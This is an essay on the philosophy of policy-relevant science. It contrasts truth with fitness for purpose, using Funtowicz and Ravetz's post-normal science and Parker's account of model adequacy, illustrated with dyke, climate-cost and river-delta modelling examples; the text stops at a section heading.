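# Quality rather than truth as the standard for policy-relevant science

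## Truth, quality and fitness for purpose

Policy-relevant science is research, modelling and expert estimation produced or used to inform a public decision. Examples include a safe limit for a pesticide, the estimated chance of a reactor accident, a projection of the sea level in 2100 and, more recently, an estimate of the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Officials usually have to act on such work before anyone can compare it with what happened, so they need a way to judge it before they can test whether it is true.

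In the early 1990s the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that, for a certain class of policy questions, the quality of information should replace truth as the guiding principle. By quality they meant how well the information serves its intended function, given its uncertainties. They named the approach post-normal science, after "normal science", the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving that researchers do within a framework none of them is questioning. How radical the proposal is depends largely on how one interprets it, and Funtowicz and Ravetz did not always state it the same way.

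### The four conditions

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, used four conditions to identify the cases they meant: facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and the decision is urgent. Their own example is preparing for a rise in sea level. The facts are uncertain because any forecast rests on a causal chain from human activity through the biosphere and the climate to the oceans, with delays of different lengths along the way. Values are in dispute because planners have to weigh the interests of current residents against those of future generations and other species. The stakes include whole harbour cities and the possible migration of people out of low-lying districts. The decision is urgent even if the water is decades away, because rebuilding and resettlement take so long to start that waiting for all the facts would be imprudent. In a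 later short guide, Funtowicz added the COVID-19 pandemic, in which governments had to choose between socially intrusive remedies while the behaviour of the variants was still uncertain.

Most research does not face these four conditions. A laboratory can repeat an experiment, leave a question open for ten years, and let referees from the same specialism decide whether the work is sound. Funtowicz and Ravetz think these practices fail under the four conditions, roughly because nobody can test the models, an answer is due anyway, and choosing which error to risk is partly a moral decision.

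They do not extend this to science in general. They think traditional peer review works well enough where uncertainty and stakes are both low. But the boundary is less clear than the list of four suggests. In the same paper, they call post-normal science appropriate when *either* uncertainty or stakes are high, which would seem to include a well-understood problem with a lot of money at stake.

### Truth, certainty, accuracy and calibration

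A statement is true when it agrees with how things are. Philosophers call this the correspondence view. *Scientific Truth*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, mentions rival accounts that equate truth with the ideal limit of inquiry. The correspondence view is convenient for policy because it separates truth from certainty. People are certain of something when their evidence leaves no room for doubt. The statement "The sea at Rotterdam will rise by more than half a metre this century" is either true or false, but at present nobody can be certain which.

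Accuracy is a matter of how close an estimate comes to the actual value, so a forecast of 79 cm for a rise of 80 cm is strictly false but very accurate. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994), in *The worth of a songbird*, use target-shooting to distinguish accuracy from precision. Shots that cluster closely are precise, but to be accurate they must also land near the bull's-eye. They add that it can be uncertain whether there is a target at all, and they think this is the case for many computer models. They also retell an old joke about a museum attendant who tells visitors that some dinosaur bones are 56,000,012 years old, because they were 56 million years old when he started the job twelve years ago.

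A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Judging this takes many forecasts, because a single event with a 10% chance may or may not happen. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Someone who gave every town on a coast the same 10% chance of severe flooding would be perfectly calibrated if one town in ten flooded severely, but the forecasts wouldn't help any town decide whether to build.

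### A forecast and a dyke

Something is fit for purpose when it is good enough for a stated use by stated users, which is different from being accurate.

A coastal town wants a dyke that will last until 2100. The worst storm surge raises the water 3 metres above ordinary sea level, and the builders offer dykes in whole metres, so a 4-metre dyke is enough if the sea rises by less than 1 metre. If it rises by more, the town needs a 5-metre dyke. The council's forecasters expect a rise of 40 cm, give or take 50 cm. The council builds the 4-metre dyke. By 2100 the sea has risen by 80 cm.

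The forecast was poor, since the rise was twice the central estimate. It was still good enough for choosing the dyke, and not just by luck, because every rise in the forecasters' range, up to 90 cm, called for the same dyke. A better forecast would not have changed the council's choice. Funtowicz and Ravetz frame the test in much the same way in the songbird paper, where they judge quality by how well the recommended choice holds up against the uncertainties underneath it.

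Now suppose the town's harbour road floods once the sea is 50 cm higher. The same forecast is no good for deciding whether to raise the road, because its range runs from well below 50 cm to well above it. The numbers and their accuracy are the same as before, and only the use is different.

A town further up the coast faces the same surge and can choose from the same dykes. Its council relies on a forecast that the world's oceans will rise by an average of 60 cm, and the actual average is 61 cm. But the ground under the town sinks by 50 cm over the same period, and the dyke sinks with it. Relative to the dyke, the sea has risen 111 cm, and the worst surge comes over the top of a 4-metre dyke. The forecast of the global average was accurate, but the council needed to know how much the sea would rise relative to the town. A perfect local forecast would have been just as useless if it had arrived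 after the dyke was built.

Real cases of this are common enough. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out in their 1993 paper that the average concentration of a toxic substance may be adequate for general regulation but hide short peaks that do damage, or harm to especially susceptible people. In another essay, *Indicators*, they assess a forecast by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, that the world would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C over forty years. They rate its reliability as low, mainly because they judge reliability by use rather than by the width of the range. So little was known about which policies would help that they think the figure would have remained ineffective even with less uncertainty. Many scientists would object to calling a number unreliable on those grounds. "Unhelpful" seems the better word, because "unreliable" suggests that something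 is wrong with the number itself.

### What "quality rather than truth" can mean

The slogan "quality rather than truth" can mean that policy-relevant science cannot deliver certainty, that people should assess it by its fitness for purpose, or that truth is not its aim. Someone can accept either or both of the first two claims without accepting the third. Arguments about post-normal science often go wrong because one side defends the modest claim about certainty while the other attacks the bold claim about truth.

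Hardly anyone disputes that, as Funtowicz and Ravetz note in the songbird paper, no empirical science is free of uncertainty. Even the accepted values of the constants of physics have frequently moved by more than the error bar on the previous estimate. Policy research is more uncertain still. Funtowicz and Ravetz explain in *Indicators* that its data come from the field and rarely have laboratory controls, that well-structured theory is scarce, and that researchers take inputs from disciplines they don't know well enough to judge.

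Someone who wants science to aim at truth can accept all of this. A statement can be true even if nobody is certain of it, and people can still argue sensibly about whether it is true. Von Schomberg (1993), in *Science, Politics and Morality*, gives the example of a forecast that it will probably rain tomorrow in Holland. The forecast is openly uncertain, but people who disagree about it know what sort of evidence would lead them to accept it, such as an area of low pressure in the right place, so they can hope to settle whether it is true.

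Fitness for purpose is more contentious, partly because the claim comes in two strengths. The mild version is that users should ask whether a result is relevant to their decision as well as whether it is correct. This is hard to object to, given the second town's dyke. It also has support outside post-normal science. Canali (2020), a philosopher writing about scientific research in general, argues in *Towards a contextual approach to data quality* that the quality of data depends on the purpose and the context. The strong version is that fitness is the whole test, and accuracy matters only as far as the use requires it. *Uncertainty and precaution in environmental management*, a study of the precautionary principle, leans towards this version. It holds that good and bad quality have no absolute definition and that people can judge quality together only by deliberating, partly about how relevant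 the information is to the policy at hand.

The strong version raises the question of whose purpose counts. A low forecast would serve the purpose of a mayor who has already promised the cheaper dyke. Funtowicz and Ravetz saw at least some of this problem, since their account of quality assurance covers the people and purposes behind research as well as its methods and results. They assign quality assurance to an "extended peer community", in which affected people and users of the science review it alongside scientists. Its members may meet as a citizens' jury or a consensus conference, and they check the scientific inputs to a decision somewhat as referees check a paper. The definition of fitness cannot establish whether such a group would catch a mayor's misuse of a forecast, which is partly an empirical question.

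The claim that truth is not the aim does not follow from the lack of certainty, because scientists can aim at truth without being certain of reaching it. It also does not follow from the mild version of fitness, because a council can want a forecast that is both relevant and right.

Funtowicz and Ravetz came close to making this claim. In the songbird paper, they describe a science that is "no longer imagined as delivering truth". In *Post-Normal Science*, a tutorial on environmental policy, Funtowicz and Ravetz (2010) hold that under the four conditions the goal of truth "must be substantially modified", and that truth, or even factual knowledge, may be "a luxury, indeed an irrelevance". These phrases make different claims. A science might fail to "deliver" truth only because it cannot guarantee it, which repeats the point about certainty, and modifying a goal does not mean dropping it.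 Much later, in *Post-Normal Science*, a glossary entry, Kovacic and Funtowicz write that the approach "does not reject the idea of truth" but gives it a place within a more modest conception of knowledge.

A charitable reader can take the founders to mean only that true facts do not settle a policy by themselves, a point they do make in 1993 and that few people would contest. But they also used the word "irrelevance" in print, which supports a less charitable reading, and critics have questioned the shift. Karpinska, a sociologist of knowledge, asks in the title of a 2018 article whether science is escaping "from truth to quality".

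The bold claim that quality should replace truth as the standard resembles some respected views. Instrumentalists, who regard scientific theories as tools for prediction, have long denied that science aims at truth, in physics as much as in flood defence. They still want accurate predictions, so their view does not justify ignoring accuracy. Von Schomberg offers a reason closer to policy. He thinks that when experts from different disciplines argue about the ecological effects of releasing genetically engineered organisms, their arguments can show that a position is plausible but not that it is true, and that politicians who miss the difference treat a plausible story as a probability. This is a good reason to label such arguments honestly. It is a weaker reason to think that truth no longer matters, because there is still a fact about whether the organisms will spread.

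In the dyke example, the first council could tolerate a forecast that was 40 cm out, but not a mistake about whether the sea would stay below a metre, which is a matter of fact. The judgement that the forecast was fit for its purpose therefore depended on something that had to be true, or nearly so. Defenders of the bold claim have to explain what the forecasters should have been aiming for, if not a correct answer about the metre threshold.

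## The post-normal argument for quality

Ravetz had been writing about quality in science for about twenty years before he and Funtowicz proposed it as a replacement for truth. His early work treated quality as what keeps scientific knowledge objective, not as an alternative to truth.

### Science as craft work

In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, Ravetz (1971) described research as the creation and investigation of problems, in which scientists have to make choices and value judgements and cannot avoid errors. In the interview *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, Ravetz (2016) summed up the book by saying that researchers are craftsmen who work on "intellectually constructed classes of things and events" and do not simply discover facts.

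A chemist who reports the acidity of a lake has to decide where to take samples, at what depth and in which season, and which odd readings to throw out. A careless chemist can produce a number that looks just as good on paper. Ravetz concluded that objective knowledge depends on something subjective, the commitment of scientists to doing the job well. Truth still matters, though, because the main reason to sample carefully is that careless sampling gives wrong answers.

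He worried about whether that commitment would last. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli (2017), in *Post-normal institutional identities*, take the book's main message to be that science is a social endeavour, so the old ways of assuring quality become inadequate as science grows from a small community into a large industry. Ravetz put his hopes in a new tradition of "critical science", but he later recalled that a student at Leeds had found a serious flaw in this idea. If an idealistic and rather isolated community keeps academic science honest, it is not clear who would keep science honest in the middle of a political fight. Ravetz said that he and Funtowicz eventually found a workaround.

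Part of it was a notation that Funtowicz and Ravetz set out in their 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. They called it NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In the songbird paper, they explain that spread expresses random error and assessment expresses systematic error. Pedigree describes how close the number comes to the border with ignorance.

In this notation, the sea-level forecast for the first town's dyke would start with 40, centimetres, and plus or minus 50. The assessment entry might be that the forecasters' earlier estimates tended to be too low, and the pedigree entry that they had compared their model only with other models. Another forecast of 40 cm, give or take 50, could have much better entries under these last two headings, and a council that saw only the range could not tell the two forecasts apart. The council would still have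 to work out how much a poor pedigree should change its decision. The notation is also compatible with truth as the standard, since a systematic error is a way of being wrong.

### Models that nobody can test

In their 1993 paper, Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that scientists working on environmental policy can often offer nothing better than "essentially untestable" mathematical models and computer simulations. In the studies they describe, the inputs may be guesses collected from experts, as in many studies of industrial risk. A standard software package with well-fitting parameters may take the place of a theory. The only evidence for the output may be that it resembles the output of other untestable models.

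They also quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who thought that random variation is usually small compared with the other uncertainties in the big problems of the day. Confidence limits measure only random variation, so a narrow error bar can be misleading.

If nobody can find out in time whether a model's output is true, officials can't use truth to sort good models from bad ones. This is a reasonable point, but calling the models "untestable" is too strong. Nobody in 1993 could check a forecast for 2100, but anyone could run the same model over the previous century and compare its output with what happened. This test is weaker than a real prediction, because modellers can adjust a model until it fits the past, but it would still expose some bad models.

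A more awkward problem is that the argument applies to fitness as well. The forecast for the first town's dyke was fit for its purpose if the sea rose by less than a metre, and the council could no more test that in advance than it could test the forecast itself. Funtowicz and Ravetz would reply that reviewers can check other things, above all whether the recommended choice survives the uncertainties in the inputs. The council could do this in an afternoon by comparing each rise in the forecasters' range with the height of the dyke. This check doesn't require an exact forecast, but it does require the range to be right. If the real upper limit was 130 cm rather than 90 cm, the council would have passed a forecast that could leave the town flooded.

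### Value judgements inside the facts

A regulator can treat a chemical as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or as dangerous until someone proves it safe, and the same data may lead to opposite verdicts under the two rules. Funtowicz and Ravetz pointed out in 1993 that the choice between these rules reflects whose harm a society most wants to prevent, and that in routine science this choice is hidden in the standard methods. Researchers set their confidence limits at conventional values without thinking about them, although each setting trades false alarms against missed dangers. Funtowicz and Ravetz don't favour the most cautious rule, because, as they note in the songbird paper, there would be no more innovations if innovators had to prove everything harmless first.

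In a 1999 report for the European Environment Agency, *Information tools for environmental policy under conditions of complexity*, Funtowicz, Martinez-Alier and colleagues use the British outbreak of "mad cow" disease as their example. For years, official researchers and advisers assured the government that the disease was unlikely to pass to humans. According to the report, the advisers said little about what was at stake if they were wrong, and the government treated public alarm and expense as the main dangers. After doctors confirmed human cases, the government had to decide how many cattle to destroy. It chose the number by guessing, very roughly, how many would be enough to reassure people who ate beef.

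A fair criticism of the advice is that a person can accept "the risk is low" as a statement of fact without noticing the judgement that a low risk is good enough. But the episode became a scandal because people caught the disease, and nobody would cite it today if the reassurance had been correct.

Sometimes the hidden judgement is about which question to ask. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli describe a study of public attitudes to genetically modified crops. People wanted to know who would benefit, who had decided to develop the crops, and whether regulators could stand up to large companies. Food safety was not a prominent concern, so officials could have truthfully told them the food was safe without answering any of their questions. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli call answering the wrong question a "Type 3 error". Giving the second town an excellent forecast of the global average is the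 same mistake. Both examples support the mild version of fitness for purpose.

It is harder to conclude from hidden values that truth is the wrong standard. The obvious remedy is to state the value judgement openly and check the factual claim separately. In 1993 Funtowicz and Ravetz write that nobody can realistically separate facts from values in post-normal science, but in 1994 they recommend NUSAP partly because careful handling of uncertainty would let people separate value commitments from factual assertions. The 1994 position seems more useful, since without some separation people could not tell whether they disagreed about the chemical or about how much risk to accept.

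### The cost of waiting

Officials who wait for certainty before they act are deciding, for the time being, to let the harm continue. In the songbird paper, Funtowicz and Ravetz describe waiting for high-precision science on global warming as "a counsel of perfection indistinguishable from a counsel of despair".

They use lead in petrol as an example of how things should go, since people eventually agreed that the hazard to public health was unacceptable although they had no conclusive environmental or medical evidence. Things went wrong with dioxin, which they call a "yo-yo risk" because experts' opinion of its danger kept going up and down. They think policy on such substances should start from the uncertainty, rather than from the hope that the scientists' latest verdict is the true one.

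In the 2016 interview, Ravetz describes a case where the decisive test is unavailable. English cattle catch tuberculosis, badgers carry it, and nobody is sure how much of the infection in cattle comes from badgers. The direct way to find out would be to remove the badgers from an area and see whether the cattle recover, but European law protected the badgers and animal lovers regarded a cull as murder. Experiments on how the disease spreads gave experts conflicting results, and the cattle kept getting ill in the meantime.

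The post-normal argument is a good one against demanding certainty, but not against aiming at truth. A farmer who acts on a claim he thinks is 70% likely to be true still cares whether it is true. The argument also doesn't show that acting early is best. If expert opinion on dioxin reverses every few years, that is some reason to wait before spending a lot of money on a ban.

### Process, product, person and purpose

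If reviewers cannot check a result against the outcome, they need something else to check. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1993 that quality assurance should cover the process, the product, the person and the purpose, and that more people should take part as more of these come into question.

Funtowicz and Ravetz think the main thing to judge in basic research is the process. Referees from the same specialism know enough to infer what a research report leaves unsaid. When someone wants to use the results, the product matters too, and users can judge it without knowing much about how it was made. The person matters more in what Funtowicz and Ravetz call professional consultancy, the work of surgeons and senior engineers, where each case is different and calls for skilled judgement. Funtowicz and Ravetz would not expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complicated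 plant, and a patient can ask for a second opinion without insulting the doctor. When uncertainties or stakes are very high, the purposes of the work are also open to dispute, and everyone with a stake in the issue becomes a legitimate reviewer.

For the dyke, reviewers would ask how the forecasters arrived at their range (process), whether the range stays below a metre (product), how good the forecasters' record is and who pays them (person), and whether the mayor ordered the forecast to justify a dyke he had already promised (purpose). Most of these questions help reviewers judge indirectly whether the forecast is likely to be right. The mayor's payments to the forecasters matter because they make an error that suits him more likely. Only the question about purpose goes much further, because a correct forecast could still serve the wrong end.

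The same is true of the examples Funtowicz and Ravetz use to defend the extended peer community. In 1993 they cite Lyme disease, where local residents spotted a pattern in vague symptoms before doctors identified the tick-borne illness that caused them. In 2016 Ravetz adds Love Canal and Flint, two American communities where residents knew they were living with pollution while experts reassured them. These cases are good reasons to listen to residents because the residents were right, and Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves write that this kind of citizens' research "improves scientific knowledge".

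They also suggest that complementary medicine could be a "type-case" for post-normal science, but this example is much less persuasive. A patient may be satisfied with a herbal remedy, and in that sense find it fit for her purpose, but there is still a true answer to whether it shrinks her tumour.

Funtowicz and Ravetz recognize that an extended community could go wrong. They mention campaigners who treat scientists as "hired guns", and others whom no evidence will persuade, and they ask whether such people can be legitimate members. They reply that traditional science has always had people like this and has kept up its standards through a shared commitment to integrity. This raises the Leeds student's question again, because nobody can take that commitment for granted in a political fight. They leave maintaining quality as a "major task" for the future.

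### When truth became "a distraction"

Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli open their paper with the best-known statement of the claim that truth is not the aim of science, a passage they date to 1990. According to the passage, demands for "sound science" may conceal the values that shape research, and invoking truth as the aim of science is "a distraction, or even a diversion from real tasks". Quality, which depends on context, is presented as the better guide.

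The quotation probably dates from after 1990. Its last sentence, about the extended peer community, appears word for word in the abstract of the 1993 paper. The rest is closer to the 1999 report for the European Environment Agency, in which Funtowicz and colleagues called quality the "more robust" guiding principle and suggested that truth might be irrelevant. However, we cannot tell from shared wording alone which text came first.

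The passage's date affects how one reads the whole position. In the texts with firm dates, the founders' claims about truth grow stronger. In 1993 they insist that post-normal science does not replace traditional science, in 1994 they no longer imagine science as "delivering truth", and by 1999 they describe truth as possibly irrelevant. If the passage came from 1990, they would have started with a bold claim about truth and then moderated it. The founders give no new argument against truth in these texts to support the stronger wording, so the later phrases rest on the same points about untestable models, hidden values and urgent decisions.

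The passage refers to truth "as the goal of science", so its complaint covers honest scientists too. It could be read more charitably as a complaint only about people who invoke truth. For example, a company that calls for "sound science" whenever a regulator proposes a limit may only want to delay it. But the problem in that case is the company's insincerity.

### Nordhaus's estimate of 0.26%

In 1994 Funtowicz and Ravetz applied their approach to a well-known estimate of what a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cost the United States. The estimate came from *To Slow or Not to Slow: The Economics of the Greenhouse Effect* (Nordhaus, 1991). Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, broke down the 1981 national income of $2,415.1 billion by how much each sector depends on the climate. He put about 3% of output in highly sensitive sectors such as farming, 10% in moderately sensitive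 ones, and 87% in sectors that he thought warming would hardly affect.

He then listed eleven effects, drawing on a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Five had no number, only a question mark, a sign or the word "small". He gave a range for farms, from a loss of $10.6 billion to a gain of $9.7 billion. The other five had exact-looking figures. His total was a loss of $6.23 billion, or 0.26% of national income.

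Funtowicz and Ravetz first objected to Nordhaus's use of decimals. He had replaced the huge range for farming with its midpoint, a loss of $0.45 billion, and then summed figures stated to the nearest ten million dollars. They compared this to a museum attendant adding twelve years to the age of dinosaur bones. They also thought he had made an addition error and that the correct total was −8.55. The difference comes from one line of the table.

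| Effect (billions of 1981 dollars) | Heating as a gain | Heating as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Farms (midpoint) | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Electricity demand | −1.65 | −1.65 |
| Non-electric heating | +1.16 | −1.16 |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 | −1.55 |
| Protecting sheltered areas | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Protecting open coasts | −2.84 | −2.84 |
| Total | −6.23 | −8.55 |
| Share of national income | −0.26% | −0.35% |

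Nordhaus labels positive numbers as gains in his heading, gives the heating figure without a minus sign, and explains in the text that people will need less heating in a warmer climate, so his sum appears to be right. Funtowicz and Ravetz appear to have counted lower heating bills as a loss, although they reprinted both the figure and the heading correctly.

They made a similar slip with the range. They wrote that if Nordhaus had carried the farm uncertainty through, his result would have been an interval from −0.44% to +0.4%, and that he had tactfully ignored an "equally likely benefit". But the farm figures alone, −$10.6 billion and +$9.7 billion, are −0.44% and +0.40% of national income, so this interval seems to cover only farms. The other five figures add up to a loss of $5.78 billion, and including them gives a range from −$16.38 billion to +$3.92 billion, or from −0.68% to +0.16%.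 If every value in the farm range were equally likely, the chance of a net benefit would be about one in five, rather than roughly even.

A third slip by Funtowicz and Ravetz weakens their own case. Nordhaus thought he might raise his figure of 0.26% to about 1% to allow for what he had left out, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc", and he had a hunch that the true cost was below 2%. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that to reach 2%, the unquantified effects would have to exceed the quantified ones by a factor of around 3. The correct factor is nearly seven, since the gap between 0.26% and 2% is 1.74 percentage points, so the guesswork mattered even more than they claimed.

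Their central complaint about precision still holds. The farm range is more than three times the size of the total, and it includes both a loss and a gain. The second decimal place in 0.26% carries no information, and the first carries very little. Nordhaus's judgement about the missing effects also matters far more than his arithmetic.

But the founders' main question was whether the *recommendation* was robust. Nordhaus's paper contains stronger evidence on this than their critique does. His rule is to cut emissions until the cost of avoiding another ton equals the present value of the damage it would do. To find that value, he multiplies the damage from doubled carbon dioxide by a factor, α / [(d + δ)(d + α)]. α is 0.02, for the slow response of temperature to the gas; δ is 0.005, for the rate at which the gas leaves the atmosphere each year; and d is the discount rate minus the rate of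 economic growth. The factor is 200 when d is zero, 44.4 when d is 1% and only 7.41 when d is 4%. The resulting values of the damage from a ton, in 1989 dollars, are as follows.

| Discount rate minus growth rate | Damage ¼% of output | Damage 1% | Damage 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8.24 | $32.97 | $65.94 |
| 1% | $1.83 | $7.33 | $14.65 |
| 4% | $0.31 | $1.22 | $2.44 |

Going from the calculated damage to the top of Nordhaus's hunch multiplies the value of a ton by eight, and going from the highest discount rate to the lowest multiplies it by 27. Together they can change it more than two hundredfold, so the right amount to cut depends very heavily on inputs that were uncertain or partly ethical. The discount rate reflects, among other things, how much weight people give to the welfare of their descendants. Funtowicz and Ravetz were therefore right to suspect that the policy was not robust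 and that value judgements strongly influenced it.

Their charge that Nordhaus hid those judgements is much weaker. He printed the table, called the choice of discount rate "a thorny issue", described his damage figure as "clearly incomplete", and used the word "hunch". They also count "climatic engineering", such as shooting particles into the stratosphere, among his practical recommendations, but the page they cite lists possible responses, and Nordhaus then says he will mainly examine cuts in emissions. A hurried reader might still have remembered 0.26% and forgotten the caveats, which is a real danger with numbers like this, but that isn't the same as pretence on Nordhaus's part.

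Later research gives some idea of how wrong the calculated figure of 0.26% was. In a survey of damage estimates, Nordhaus and Moffat put the impact of 3 °C of warming at −2.04% of income, plus or minus 2.21 percentage points, after adding 25% for omitted damages. The comparison is rough, since the 1991 table covered only the United States, but the central estimate is nearly eight times the calculated figure and almost exactly at the limit of the hunch. The hunch, which Funtowicz and Ravetz considered guesswork, has therefore held up better than the calculation, which looked like science. This result partly supports their argument and partly supports Nordhaus. The impact also remains uncertain, since the new range includes zero.

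Funtowicz and Ravetz present their critique as an illustration of how people can judge the quality of a technical argument "independently of a technical analysis of the subject-matter". They partly succeed, since anyone can see that a range of $20 billion is far larger than a figure of $1.16 billion. But they got the sign of the heating figure wrong, and finding that error required asking what the figure stood for and whether their correction was true.

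### Ravetz's later view of truth

Many years later, in notes for a workshop, Ravetz asked whether post-normal science had "jettisoned Truth" and replaced it with political correctness. He answered, "Not at all!" He described truth as real but complicated, and distinguished the truth of a claim from truth in relationships and from truthfulness, a matter of personal integrity. He added that each generation has to fight for truth again, as it does for liberty.

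In the same notes he called the traditional focus on truth philosophically problematic and damaging to the practice of science. He thought it damaging because students learn to regard every error as incompetence, and are then bewildered by the mess and confusion of real research. That is a sensible criticism of how universities teach science. He thought it philosophically problematic because science advances partly by showing that some accepted facts are false. But this seems to support truth as a standard, because nobody can show that an accepted fact is false without a standard of truth.

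Together, the founders' texts strongly support the claim that policy-relevant science cannot deliver certainty. They also make a good case for assessing that science by its fitness for purpose, as long as fitness includes being right about whatever the decision depends on. But they support the claim that truth is not the aim only with some memorable phrases, which their own examples contradict and which Ravetz eventually disowned. He also described the founding papers as "just sketches of a doctrine", which may explain why the phrases vary so much.

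## Judging models by their adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers who study scientific models arrived at a standard much like fitness for purpose, largely independently of Funtowicz and Ravetz. They started from the technical puzzle of what someone learns when a computer model passes a test, given that scientists rely on models containing assumptions they know to be false.

### Why nobody can verify a model of an aquifer

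In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz published an influential paper in *Science* on the words "verification" and "validation", which modellers often used for their checks on simulations. To verify a model literally means to establish that it is true. Oreskes and her colleagues argued that this is possible only for a closed system, such as arithmetic, where a proof can take account of everything relevant. Natural systems are open. Water, heat and chemicals move in and out of them, and nobody can measure every part.

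A good match with observations doesn't solve the problem, because more than one set of assumptions can produce the same match. Suppose a model of an aquifer overestimates both how much rain soaks into the ground and how easily water passes through the rock. The two errors can cancel, so the model gives the right water level in every well but is still wrong about how fast a chemical spill will spread. Oreskes and her colleagues suggested that modellers speak of "confirming" a model instead, and admit that the support is always partial and that past success does not guarantee future success.

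The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) goes further than the earlier claim that science cannot deliver certainty. In *Model Evaluation*, she objects that even "confirmed" is misleading, since most models are false from the outset. Modellers deliberately leave out some processes and simplify others, and it makes little sense to collect evidence that a model is true when they already know it isn't. Calling a model confirmed can also be dangerous, because people who think the well measurements have confirmed the aquifer model in general may trust what it predicts about the spill.

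Parker proposes that evaluators test a different hypothesis, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Each new purpose needs its own evidence. Working scientists were already familiar with the idea. Parker quotes a 2007 US National Research Council report that describes model evaluation as deciding whether a model is suitable for its intended purpose. But the people who wrote about adequacy for a purpose had said little about what "adequate" meant.

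### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Parker defines a model's adequacy for a purpose in two ways. A model is adequate *in an instance* if the user achieves the purpose by using it on that occasion. It is adequate *in a type of use* if users of a certain kind, working in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose with it. How likely success must be depends partly on how important the purpose is.

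Her example of the second kind is a model of storm surges on the American coast. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water at particular places will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate if they are very likely to get this right whenever they use it in their usual way and under ordinary conditions, which include a climate like today's and computers with power. By contrast, if a climate scientist uses a model once and correctly concludes that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, the model is adequate in that instance, even if she would usually go wrong when she applied it to other changes in the climate.

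The forecast for the first town's dyke was adequate in this instance because the 4-metre dyke held, but the town was lucky if forecasters who work this way give ranges that miss the actual rise half the time. When it was building the dyke, the council needed to know whether such forecasters' ranges usually contain the actual rise.

Parker thinks a model is unlikely to be adequate in a type of use by luck if the type covers more than a few occasions. This seems right, but it leaves the evaluator to decide how broad the type should be. The same forecasters might do well on coasts where the ground is stable and badly on coasts where it sinks, so a single verdict on all their sea-level forecasts could mislead towns on either kind of coast.

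In this scheme, a model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but its fitness is a matter of degree. To compare models, an evaluator ranks possible achievements from the least acceptable, P<sub>min</sub>, to the most desirable, P<sub>max</sub>. One model is fitter than another if it is adequate for a higher-ranking achievement. For a sea-level forecast, the lowest rank might be getting within 50 cm of the actual rise, and the highest getting within 5 cm. If one model is very likely to come within 20 cm and another only within 40 cm, the first is fitter.

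This works well when people want more of one thing. It is less helpful when they want several things, because someone has to decide whether a forecast accurate to within 20 cm that takes ten years ranks above one accurate to within 40 cm that takes one year. Evaluators need such a ranking to apply the definition, which does not include a way to produce it.

### Target, user, method and circumstances

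Parker argues that a model has to suit its target (the thing it represents), its user, the user's method and the circumstances all at once, so an evaluator can't judge its quality only by comparing it with its target. Her examples include failures to meet each of these four requirements.

| What the model has to suit | How a model can fail |
|---|---|
| Target | A climate model with no internal ocean dynamics can't show how those dynamics will change |
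| User | Very accurate equations are too complicated for the user to see what explains the result |
| Method | A simplification magnifies common errors in the starting data |
| Circumstances | Vibration disrupts a sensitive physical model |

Parker argues that the best way to represent the target can itself depend on the user and the method. This is a stronger claim than the familiar point that a model should be cheap and convenient as well as accurate. The simplification in the third row, for example, might do no harm if the forecasters had another way of estimating their starting data. A set of equations that describes the world less well may also be a better explanation for people who have to understand it.

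Her main real-world case is similar to the dyke example. Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) built a model to help the Dutch government compare ways of managing floods and fresh water in the Rhine delta up to 2100. They had to screen many policies under many climate scenarios within a five-year programme, so the model had to run quickly. They also wanted it to be easy to change and to explain to the people affected. According to Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, the team accepted inaccuracies that were too small to matter to the decision-makers.

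That condition is nearly the same as the one the first council's forecast met. It also means the Dutch model still had to be accurate enough to rank the policies in the right order. A fast, transparent model that ranked them wrongly would have been useless or even harmful, because officials would have understood and believed it.

### Testing adequacy

The obvious way to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose is to use it for that purpose and check the results. For a model of wind turbine output, an evaluator can compare many predictions with the power the turbines produced. Testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor this way would mean waiting for an accident. Projections under several emission scenarios can't all be checked either, because at most one of the scenarios will happen.

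In such cases, Parker recommends indirect evidence. Evaluators can look at how the modellers built the model, check its parts separately, and see how well it does in similar situations. For instance, a reactor model might do well at simulating the spread of other materials over flat ground. If the reactor stands among hills, that success is weak evidence, and she admits that it can be hard to work out how weak.

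Haasnoot and colleagues combined several of these methods. They checked whether the model correctly placed past water levels in key lakes above or below the level at which serious damage begins, and whether changes to the dykes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts and stakeholders found plausible. The first check is a good test because it compares the model with the facts at the threshold that matters. The second is weaker because experts may share the modellers' mistakes. Parker notes that the team then declared the model adequate without explaining why passing these checks was enough.

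Errors in one part of a model don't always count against it. If a model of a river delta overstated the river's flow and a later step corrected for this, the result could be as good as if both steps were right. So an evaluator who finds a large error in one component can't conclude much without knowing how the model is supposed to achieve its purpose. An evaluator judging only whether the model represents the world accurately can count each error against it separately.

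This is a fair description of how models work, but it should worry users of long-range forecasts, because errors that cancel in the present climate may not cancel in a warmer one. A model that succeeds because its parts are nearly right is more likely to remain reliable when conditions change than one that succeeds because its errors cancel. Representational accuracy therefore has the most practical value where direct tests are impossible, and policy-relevant models are often used in such cases.

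### Objections to the account

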